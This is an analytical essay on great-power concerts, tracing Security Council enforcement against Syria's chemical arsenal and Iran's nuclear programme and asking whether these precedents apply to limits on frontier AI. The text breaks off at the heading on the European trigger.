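# Great-power concerts: constraining third states versus restraining their own members

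## What a great-power concert is, and whom it binds

In a great-power concert, the strongest states jointly manage a security problem through regular consultation and agreed action. Its members are the great powers that help set its terms. A third state, or outsider, is one on which the members impose terms without admitting it as an equal.

Great powers have cooperated in this way for two different purposes. One is to constrain outsiders by jointly denying them a capability. In 2013 the UN Security Council required Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and in 2015 six powers agreed with Iran on limits to its nuclear programme. The other purpose is mutual restraint, in which great powers limit their own capabilities, as the leading naval powers did in 1922 when they capped their battleship fleets.

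The United States and China were among the states that imposed arms control terms on Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2015. Both cases are common examples of arms control backed by enforcement, which makes them tempting precedents for limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but those limits would fall on the United States and China themselves.

### The Concert of Europe

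Great-power concerts take their name from the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation that Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia set up after defeating Napoleon in 1815 and soon opened to France. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), the political scientist Robert Jervis counted only three concerts in modern history: 1815 to 1854 (at full strength only until 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. He conceded that the last two may never really have existed.

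For Jervis, a concert differed from an ordinary balance of power because its members "did not play the game as hard as they could". Each passes up chances to exploit a neighbour's temporary weakness because it expects the others to do the same, whereas a state in an ordinary balance of power holds back because its rivals block it or because it expects them to. Three habits supported this restraint after 1815. The powers met often and regarded changes to the status quo as illegitimate until all had agreed. They negotiated jointly with third parties, especially Turkey, which put more pressure on the Turks and let each power see that no other was making a private deal. They also wrote self-denying clauses into their treaties. Britain, however, often stayed away from the conferences, and its foreign secretary George Canning thought them useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did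 not.

Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why concerts are so rare. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD, where the first letter is the player's own move, so each most wants to defect while the other cooperates and least wants the reverse. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up at DD, although both would have preferred CC. Cooperation can survive if the game repeats, and Jervis argued that this is more likely when DC is only a little better than CC, CD is only a little worse than DD, and DD is far worse than CC.

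A long war against a would-be hegemon changes all these gaps in ways that favor cooperation. The victors dread another war, so mutual defection (DD) looks terrible to them. Each also expects the rest of the coalition to help a member that a partner has cheated, which makes cooperating while a partner defects (CD) less bad, and to oppose the cheater, which makes defecting while a partner cooperates (DC) less tempting.

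Jervis held that this safety net works only with more than two major states, and he suspected that the lack of a third contributed to the concert's quick breakdown after 1945. That makes the idea harder to apply to AI, where two states are well ahead of the rest. Concerts also weaken over time, as memories of the war and fear of the defeated state fade, and as each member remembers the occasions when it held back but discounts those when others did.

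Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* (2017), objected to Jervis's approach on the grounds that if concerts form only after a great war, nobody can build one to prevent a great war. The objection seems fair to Jervis's definition but weaker against the theory behind it, since something other than a war, such as a shared fear of a weapon, could in principle change the powers' payoffs in the same way. Defining a concert as powers consulting and acting jointly leaves open how they came to do so.

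### Outsiders, members, allies and treaty parties

Alliances and universal treaties also involve great powers and binding promises, so it helps to set the four arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | Whom the terms bind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining outsiders | The great powers | A third state | Syria, 2013 |
| Mutual restraint | The great powers | The great powers themselves | Naval limits, 1922 |
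| Alliance | The allies | The allies, who promise one another help against an adversary | NATO |
| Universal treaty | The states that negotiate it | Every state that joins | Chemical Weapons Convention |

Real cases mix these. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same month that the Council acted, so both a universal treaty and a great-power order applied to it. The old Concert mixed them too. In the treaty that coordinated their efforts to force Turkey to grant Greece independence, Britain, France and Russia also promised to seek no territory, no exclusive influence and no commercial advantage that other nations could not equally obtain. The five powers made a similar promise over Belgium. Jervis conceded that the powers repeated such words so often that they perhaps became a ritual, but he thought they were commitments that a state could not break lightly.

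The treaty on Greece constrained an outsider and also restrained its own signatories. They gave up a share of the spoils, but the treaty did not limit the armies and fleets they already had. Forgoing gains is much easier than limiting capabilities, which is what a limit on AI would require.

The payoffs probably differ as well. When great powers deny a weapon to an outsider that none of them wants armed, each mostly wants that outcome anyway. The temptation to defect comes from side interests, such as trade with the target or loyalty to a client. When they limit themselves, each gives up something it values, and a partner's secret cheating threatens it directly, so the situation is much closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

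### The veto and Chapter VII

The United Nations Security Council is a standing body through which the great powers can act as a concert. Chapter V of the UN Charter names five permanent members (the P5): China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects ten more members for two-year terms. Under Article 25 every UN member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions.

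The Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications. If it considers those measures inadequate, it may take military action under Article 42.

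A state can hold a seat on the Council without being part of a working concert. Jervis dated the end of the post-war concert to 1946, a year after the founders signed the Charter, but the voting rules are still in force eight decades later. *Imagining justice for Syria* (Van Schaack, 2020) describes a revival of cooperation after the Cold War, when the permanent members tried to work by consensus and the Council's output rose from about 15 resolutions a year to more than 50. The war in Syria ended this cooperation, and by 2020 Russia had cast fourteen vetoes that protected the Syrian government, often joined by China.

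The veto comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter. Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters need nine of fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice an abstention counts as concurring, so each of the five can veto a text only by voting against it.

Votes in 2026 show how this works. On 11 March the Council adopted a resolution on the war in the Middle East with 13 votes, while China and Russia abstained. A Russian draft put to the vote straight afterwards won only four votes, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. It needed nine, so it would have failed even without the American vote against it. On 17 September a US draft to extend the mandate of a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran won 11 votes but failed because Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China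 veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

Permanent members cannot veto the Security Council's procedural decisions. In September 1950 the Council invited a representative of the People's Republic of China to its meetings although two permanent members voted against it, according to *Article 27*, an official United Nations survey of early voting practice.

Suppose most of the Security Council wants sanctions against one of its five permanent members. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the decision is not procedural and needs the concurrence of all five, including the target. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional bodies. The target can therefore veto sanctions against itself.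 It can also block them earlier by vetoing the finding that a threat to the peace exists.

The founders of the United Nations deliberately gave the great powers a veto over enforcement, including enforcement against themselves. The American Historical Association, in *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), explained that one of the Big Five could vote on "applying economic or military sanctions to itself". It doubted that American opinion would have supported ratification of a Charter without some such protection. The jurist Richard Goldstone has expressed the usual view that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would not have joined without the veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), which quotes him, disputes how inevitable the veto's scope was. Perhaps the founders could have agreed on a narrower one.

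On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. Eleven members voted for the draft, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Norway objected that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* (2022). Lederer and Peltz (2022) reported in *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution demanding end to Ukraine attack* that the sponsors had already removed the reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter to win support. This strengthened Norway's objection, because the duty to abstain clearly does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

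A permanent member can still face consequences for its actions. The United States and the European Union announced their own sanctions on Russia that week, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, whoever the attacker is. In 2022 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, required itself to meet within ten working days of every Council veto, though Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that the debate cannot override the veto. The objecting member can, however, prevent the Council from obliging every other state to join in measures against it.

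The UN Charter does provide for limits on the great powers' own weapons. Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for planning a system to regulate armaments, with help from a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs. But the Council only formulates plans "to be submitted to the Members of the United Nations". The permanent members are therefore bound only by limits they consent to, and the Council does not enforce those limits afterwards.

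### The argument under test

The case against drawing lessons for AI from Syria and Iran runs as follows.

1. The efforts to remove Syria's chemical weapons and to limit Iran's nuclear programme succeeded.
2. They succeeded partly because the permanent members shared an interest in denying those weapons to those states.
3. The members gave up nothing themselves.
4. Limits on AI would bind the United States and China.
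5. So those successes are weak evidence on whether anyone could enforce limits on AI.

The fifth premise does not quite follow from the first four. It also depends on the assumptions that enforcement worked because the target was an outsider, and that little of what worked would carry over to a member. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still think that inspection methods, for instance, would work well enough on members.

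The premises are also less secure than they appear. Premise 1 depends on what counts as success and when one looks. If it fails, there is no precedent for the optimist to cite or the sceptic to question. Statements from the time support premise 2. When the Council adopted its Syria resolution by 15 votes to none, US Secretary of State John Kerry credited cooperation among the five permanent members, while Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that the text allowed no automatic use of force or sanctions, as the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013) records. Their remarks suggest a shared interest in denial, with some disagreement about how far to take it. One real sacrifice would weaken the "nothing" in premise 3. Premise 4 holds for limits on what the leading developers may build, but not for a joint effort by Washington and Beijing to keep powerful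 AI out of other hands, which would look much more like the Syrian case.

Testing the argument means putting the same five questions to cases of both kinds.

1. **Whom did the arrangement bind?** The formal parties and the states that actually had to change their behaviour are sometimes different lists.
2. **What did the members give up?** Weapons in hand cost more to surrender than weapons on a drawing board, and a promise to take no advantage may cost very little.
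3. **Who could detect a violation?** Jervis's condition was "timely warning": knowing about a breach helps only if the knowledge comes early enough to act on.
4. **Who could punish it?** For an outsider the answer may be the Council. For a permanent member that objects it has to be somebody else, usually the other parties acting on their own account.
5. **What ended or weakened the arrangement?** A violation is only one possibility. A party can also leave openly, or the interest that held the members together can fade.

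## Syria, 2013: removing a chemical arsenal by joint order

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus, killing more than a thousand people. France put the number at nearly 1,400. Five weeks later the Security Council ordered the government of Bashar al-Assad to give up its chemical weapons. By the end of June 2014 the last of Syria's declared chemicals had left the country by ship.

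### From Ghouta to Resolution 2118

The United States prepared to strike Syria in response. Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part, and President Barack Obama then said he would ask Congress for authorisation, which Congress looked unlikely to give. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons, but was not about to do it. Russia, Assad's most powerful backer, proposed such a handover the same day. Syria agreed within days, although its government had until then refused to admit having chemical weapons.

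Kerry and Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, worked out the terms in Geneva and announced them on 14 September as the *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The two countries gave Syria a week to list its agents, munitions and sites, and it submitted a list on 19 September. Russia and the United States had reached a "shared assessment" of the type and amount of weapons Syria held, so a grossly false list would have contradicted Russia, Assad's patron, as well as the United States.

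On 27 September in The Hague, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted a timetable based on the framework. That evening in New York, the Security Council made the timetable binding on Syria in *Resolution 2118 (2013)*.

| Deadline | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | Inspectors start work in Syria | Met |
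| 27 October 2013 | Inspectors visit every site on Syria's list | They reached 21 of 23; fighting kept them from two |
| 1 November 2013 | Syria destroys its equipment for making agents and filling munitions | Met for declared equipment |
| 30 June 2014 | Syria eliminates all chemical weapons material and equipment | The last declared chemicals left on 23 June; destruction abroad ran until January 2016 |

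Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most were precursors, which an army mixes to make nerve agents shortly before use, and about 20 tonnes were ready-made mustard agent. Syria missed several interim deadlines for bringing the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and in May 2014 about 7 per cent remained at one site that convoys could not reach. All 1,300 tonnes were eventually shipped out or destroyed in Syria. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the cargo, with Russian, Chinese and British warships among the escorts, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

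The inspection terms were unusually strict. Syria had to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered" access to any site and any person they thought important, and it could not choose or reject the inspectors. The Security Council also barred all other states from obtaining chemical weapons or related technology from Syria. The OPCW's Executive Council ended its decision by stating that it "does not create any precedent for the future", a warning that people who later cite the Syrian example rarely repeat.

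On punishment, the framework had said that the Security Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII". The Americans won firmer wording in paragraph 21 of the resolution, in which the Council "decides" to "impose measures under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter" in the event of non-compliance or any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria. But the paragraph names no measures and does not settle who determines that a breach has occurred. Any sanction would need a second resolution, which Russia or any other permanent member could veto.

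### What the permanent members wanted

The UN Security Council's record of the vote shows that five governments agreed about the weapons and little else. Kerry said air strikes could have achieved the original American aim, to "degrade and deter" Syria's chemical capability, but that peaceful elimination would achieve more. He wanted binding obligations, full access for inspectors and consequences if Assad failed to comply. France had set three conditions: that the Council treat chemical attacks as a threat to international peace, demand justice for those responsible and provide for Chapter VII measures. Britain's William Hague stressed the norm against chemical weapons and accountability for breaking it, and urged the Council to use its new unity to get aid into Syria.

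Lavrov, by contrast, said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII. Any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved" and any response proportionate. He wanted the OPCW to lead the work, with full respect for Syrian sovereignty. He also put part of the responsibility on the opposition's foreign sponsors, who had to keep chemical weapons away from extremists. China's Wang Yi was mostly concerned with preventing another war in the Middle East. He also recalled that Japanese forces had used chemical weapons against China in the Second World War.

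It is hard to say how far this shared interest produced the result, because the United States was threatening to bomb Syria at the time. France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, credited the threat. So did the Arms Control Association, whose *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) judged that Assad could escape strikes only by verifiably disarming. The timing supports them. In March 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council voiced concern about possible chemical attacks, but the great powers acted together only once an American attack looked possible. Yet strikes alone could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country in civil war. That took Assad's cooperation, which Russia was best placed to obtain. Russia, for its part, wanted to spare an ally from attack and keep the weapons from jihadists. The threat probably explains the deal's timing,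 and the shared interest explains why it took the form of joint disarmament. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could draw on a shared interest, but a similar threat by one against the other would risk nuclear war.

### The members' own stockpiles

The deal required no permanent member to give up a weapon. The United States shelved a strike that Obama was struggling to get authorised, and several members contributed money, ships and experts. These steps were modest and did not reduce any member's capabilities.

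The five permanent members of the Security Council had already renounced chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production, stockpiling and use, entered into force in April 1997, and all five had ratified it by the end of that year. Of the five, only Russia and the United States declared stockpiles, both far larger than Syria's. The Convention gave them ten years to destroy these, with one possible extension of up to five more. Both took the full extension and still missed the deadline.

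| State | Declared stock | Final deadline | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | April 2012 | July 2023 |
| Syria | About 1,300 tonnes | June 2014 | January 2016 (declared stock only) |

When Russia and the United States gave Syria nine months to disarm, Russia had destroyed roughly three quarters of its own chemical stock and the United States about 90 per cent. Each still held at least twice as much as Syria declared. In December 2011 the other parties to the Convention had voted to let the two states continue destroying their stocks after the deadline, with extra reporting, and did not find them in breach. Only Iran voted against. In 2023 the OPCW verified that every stockpile declared under the Convention had been destroyed (UN News, *Syria*, 2025).

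Premise 3 of the argument under test, that the members gave up nothing, is true of the 2013 deal but misleading about chemical weapons in general. The United States and Russia destroyed about 68,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty that bound them both. Both finished, though Russia was five years late and the United States eleven. This is evidence for mutual restraint, and someone hopeful about limits on AI could reasonably cite it.

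The Syrian case is weaker evidence than the tonnage suggests, because by the 1990s neither the American nor the Russian military had much use for chemical weapons. Both had nuclear weapons, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stock in 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect. When members enforce a ban they already accept, they ask the outsider to join them under a common rule, and they give up nothing they still want. If they ban a weapon they keep themselves, they are protecting an advantage. The outsider then has a grievance, and each member stands to lose something if the rule is ever extended to it. Frontier AI fits neither description well, because the United States and China have not renounced it and are still competing to build it.

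The members also accepted much lighter inspection than they imposed on Syria. Under the Convention, any party can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but the inspected state may negotiate over what inspectors see once they arrive. No party has ever requested one. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Syria had no comparable rights. The United States and China therefore might not admit inspectors on the terms imposed on Syria.

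At least one permanent member has also faced a serious accusation. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. More than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats, but the Security Council imposed no measures on Russia.

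### What the inspectors removed and what they missed

According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and of all the declared chemicals shipped out in 2014. The removal mattered a great deal because the Islamic State seized much of eastern Syria that summer and could have captured a stock of sarin precursors. No later chemical attack in the war killed nearly as many people as Ghouta, though it is hard to know how much of that is due to the removal.

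Chemical attacks resumed before the last shipment left. Investigators later concluded that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine on the town of Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin in March 2015. Because chlorine has industrial uses, the Convention bans it only as a weapon and lets states keep it for peaceful purposes, so removing the stockpile could not have prevented these attacks.

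Sarin is different because it has no significant civilian use. Government aircraft dropped it on Ltamenah in March 2017, according to OPCW investigators, and an attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people days later. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded from the Ltamenah attack that the government had either hidden some of its sarin in 2013 or made more since.

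Both are possible, because inspectors could verify only what Syria listed. Its declaration covered 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, and the government later acknowledged that the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW has reported 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and had settled only seven by May 2026. The inspectors gave what Robert Jervis would have called timely warning that something was missing, but they could not say where it was, and the states they warned did not agree on what to do.

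### Why the Council did not punish the attacks

At first the permanent members kept up some cooperation. In March 2015 the UN Security Council (2015) adopted Resolution 2209, which condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and repeated the warning about Chapter VII. Russia and 13 other members voted for it, and Venezuela abstained. That August the Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW body to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks.

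The agreement ended once the investigators blamed Assad's government. By late 2016 they had held its forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one attack with mustard agent. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States put forward a resolution to sanction Syrian officials and organisations and ban the supply of helicopters to the government. This would have been the second decision that paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118 required. Nine members voted for it, the minimum needed, but Russia and China vetoed it.

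Russia then ended the investigation by vetoing extensions of the Mechanism's mandate on 24 October, 16 November and 17 November 2017, although the three drafts won 11, 11 and 12 votes. Two days after the first veto, the investigators blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that they had never visited the town and could not vouch for how samples had reached them. Those are fair objections to the method, but Russia could have pressed for better methods while letting the work continue. Its vetoes blocked the body best placed to supply the "100 per cent" proof it had demanded in 2013.

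The shared interest covered removing Assad's declared weapons but not punishing him. Removal had protected him from an American attack, whereas sanctions would have weakened him in a war that Russia had joined on his side in 2015. Resolution 2118 had no mechanism for dealing with this conflict of interest. The 2015 Iran deal included one, the snapback procedure, under which a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions on the target but not to block them.

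Syria had no seat on the Security Council, yet a member's veto shielded it from sanctions almost as completely as its own veto would have. This complicates the assumption that enforcement worked because Syria was an outsider. An AI agreement would face the same obstacle to sanctions from the start, so the failure to sanction Syria may be a better guide to it than the removal of Syria's arsenal.

Some punishment came without the Security Council's authorization. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France in April 2018 after an attack on Douma. The OPCW was able to do more than the Security Council because no state has a veto there. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to set up their own team to identify attackers. The team blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah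 attacks, and in July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Assad's government never complied. In April 2021 the OPCW's members imposed a mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member state in this way, according to Newsday (2026).

### The search since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and had information pointing to over 100 beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Buried barrels contained traces of chemical warfare agents, and the inspectors found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared sites. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that the government had reported, and the regional war forced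 the inspectors to leave Syria for some weeks in the spring.

In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council on 3 September that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. The American representative described the bombs as similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun.

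A change of government achieved what the threat of Chapter VII measures had not, but it has not settled the argument among the permanent members. At the same September meeting, Russia said it still had "reasonable doubts" about attributing the finds to Assad's government, since armed groups had controlled much of the country during the war. It also accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the case for over ten years to put pressure on Syria.

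Nineteen of the 26 issues with the original declaration remained open at that point. In early November, inspectors found more equipment that they believe Assad's forces used to produce or deliver chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency account of a speech by the OPCW's director-general. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts his country can ever give a completely accurate declaration. He partly blames Israeli air strikes, which have made the remnants harder to find.

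## Iran, 2006 to 2026: a shared demand that came apart

The permanent members cooperated on Iran's nuclear programme for longer than on Syria's chemical weapons. They also gave the 2015 deal a way around the veto, which had made the threat against Syria ineffective.

The dispute was about uranium enrichment, in which fast-spinning centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need a share of 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said its programme was peaceful. It had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, though the treaty lets the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep theirs. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) opened talks with Iran in 2003. China, Russia and the United States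 joined them in 2006, and the six became known as the P5+1, for the five permanent members plus Germany.

### From sanctions to a deal

In February 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour. Over the next four years the Council passed six resolutions on Iran, and all five permanent members voted for every one of them. One of them, Resolution 1835 of September 2008, only repeated earlier demands.

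| Resolution | Main content | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | Iran must suspend enrichment | 14, 1, 0 |
| 1737, December 2006 | Ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile technology; asset freezes; a sanctions committee | 15, 0, 0 |
| 1747, March 2007 | Ban on Iranian arms exports | 15, 0, 0 |
| 1803, March 2008 | More asset freezes and the first travel bans | 14, 0, 1 |
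| 1929, June 2010 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on its ballistic missile work; a panel of experts | 12, 2, 1 |

Russia and China supported these resolutions partly because they had weakened them. Resolution 1737 made an exception for the Bushehr power reactor, which Russia was building, and none of the six stopped Iran from selling oil. The harshest measures came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and the United States threatened, under a new law, to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013.

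Iran kept enriching uranium despite the Council's demands that it stop. It had 164 centrifuges running in a test array in early 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013. That year, in secret talks in Oman, American officials indicated that Iran might be allowed to continue some enrichment. Iranians then elected as president Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the confrontation. An interim agreement followed in November 2013. The P5+1, the European Union and Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

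| Subject | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent until 2013 | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | More than 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Enriching uranium | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
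| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production | None | Continuous | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium mines and mills | None | Continuous | 25 years |

American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, five votes on a commission of the eight parties could require access within 24 days. The United States, the E3 and the European Union together had five votes, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from this either.

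In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. The UN sanctions resolutions lapsed in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed the first Iranian steps. The European Union lifted its oil embargo, and the United States suspended its sanctions on foreign companies that dealt with Iran. Iran regained access to money frozen abroad, and the US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of it. The UN kept its limits on arms sales for five more years and those on missiles for eight, while the United States kept its ban on most American trade with Iran indefinitely.

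The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records the speeches. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, credited both diplomacy and sanctions. Russia's Vitaly Churkin hoped that the experience would help "to resolve other international challenges". The Council was more cautious in the resolution itself, where paragraph 27 states that the deal set no precedent for any other state. The decision on Syria's chemical weapons two years earlier had included a similar clause.

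### Enforcement costs and compliance costs

The five permanent members together held more than 15,000 nuclear warheads in 2015, and the deal placed no limits on them. Malaysia's delegate voted for Resolution 2231 and called on the nuclear powers to take their own disarmament obligations more seriously, but none of the five offered to do so.

They still gave up something. Russia had agreed in 2007 to sell Iran S-300 air-defence missiles for about $800 million. It cancelled the delivery in 2010, although Resolution 1929 did not clearly cover such missiles, and Iran sued for roughly $4 billion. China cut its purchases of Iranian oil by about a fifth in 2012. European refineries had to replace a supplier, and the French carmaker Peugeot stopped shipping parts to one of its largest markets. The United States had the least left to lose because it had banned most trade with Iran since 1995.

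These are enforcement costs, which a state bears when it makes another state obey a rule. Iran bore the deal's compliance costs, the costs of obeying the rules, when it dismantled some 13,000 centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia.

What a state gives up to enforce a demand on another country shrinks as that country complies. Had Iran suspended enrichment in 2006, Russia could have delivered its missiles and China could have bought all the oil it liked. When states agree to limit themselves, they give up the most under full compliance, since every party is then going without something it wanted. A state can also quietly ease its enforcement against others, by inspecting fewer cargoes or overlooking a few tankers, and lose little security, whereas a state that dismantles its own weapons has to worry about whether its rival has done the same.

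Sanctions relief, which rewarded Iran for complying, belongs in neither category. It was hardly a sacrifice for Europe and China, because it reopened a market. The United States, however, gave up leverage built over many years, and relief was the most contested part of the deal there. Relief was also a promise that bound members, and it was the first major promise in the deal that anyone broke.

So premise 3 of the argument under test, that the members gave up nothing, is false in general but true of weapons. The claim about weapons is the one that matters for AI, because the United States and China would bear the burden of compliance if they limited their own AI development, and under the Iran deal no great power did that with a capability of its own.

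### How snapback reversed the veto

If Iran cheated after the UN sanctions were lifted, the Western powers would normally need a new resolution to restore them, and Russia or China could veto it. The negotiators therefore created snapback, a procedure in paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231.

1. Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another. It needed no second state to agree.
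2. The notification started a 30-day clock. If no Council member had submitted a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.
3. The draft had to be a resolution to *keep the sanctions lifted*.
4. If the Council had not adopted it by the end of the thirtieth day, all six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight, Greenwich Mean Time.

Snapback depended on its third step. The proposal was to continue sanctions relief, rather than the usual one to impose sanctions, so a veto brought the sanctions back instead of preventing them. The United States, Britain or France could do this alone. Any seven members could also do it by not voting in favour, which would leave the draft short of the nine votes it needed. Germany could start the process although it had no permanent seat or veto, and Russia and China could not stop it.

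By voting for Resolution 2231, Russia and China gave up for ten years the power to block the return of earlier sanctions on Iran. They valued that power, and surrendering it is the closest thing in the deal to mutual restraint. But it concerned only Iran's punishment, and neither had to accept a procedure under which the Council could punish Russia or China.

Snapback would be hard to turn against a permanent member. It restores sanctions that the Council has already imposed, and the Council has never imposed any on the United States or China, either of which would veto the first set. The procedure was also one-sided. Any participant's failure to perform, including Washington's, could count as "non-performance" under paragraph 11, but the sanctions that returned under paragraph 12 were always those on Iran. If Iran had used snapback over an American breach, it would have restored the sanctions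 against itself. Its only real remedy was to stop complying with the deal, and the Council noted in paragraph 13 that Iran would do so if the sanctions returned.

### The first break, 2018 to 2021

Iran kept to the deal's main limits for more than three years, as IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed. On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. He objected that its limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Renewed American sanctions again threatened foreign companies. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project, and a European channel for trade with Iran completed a single transaction before its owners closed it.

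Nobody punished the United States for leaving. The deal had no penalty for a member that withdrew its promised sanctions relief, and the other five could not replace that relief because their companies feared losing the American market more than they wanted the Iranian one. This is discouraging evidence on whether an agreement can hold a great power to its word.

Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps, which it described as a lawful response to the American breach. It passed the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019, then enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. It also curtailed inspections. Iran announced most of these steps in advance.

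In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant, even though Trump had announced that the country was leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. The administration declared the sanctions restored in September, but almost everyone else ignored the declaration, and Joe Biden's administration withdrew the claim the following February. Snapback was designed to run automatically, but it still depended on other governments accepting that the state invoking it had the right to do so.

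Talks to revive the deal began in Vienna in April 2021 and failed. By then Iran had learned a lot about running advanced centrifuges, and returning to the old limits could not undo that. Iran also wanted a guarantee, which Biden could not give, that a later American president would not withdraw from the deal again.

### The European trigger

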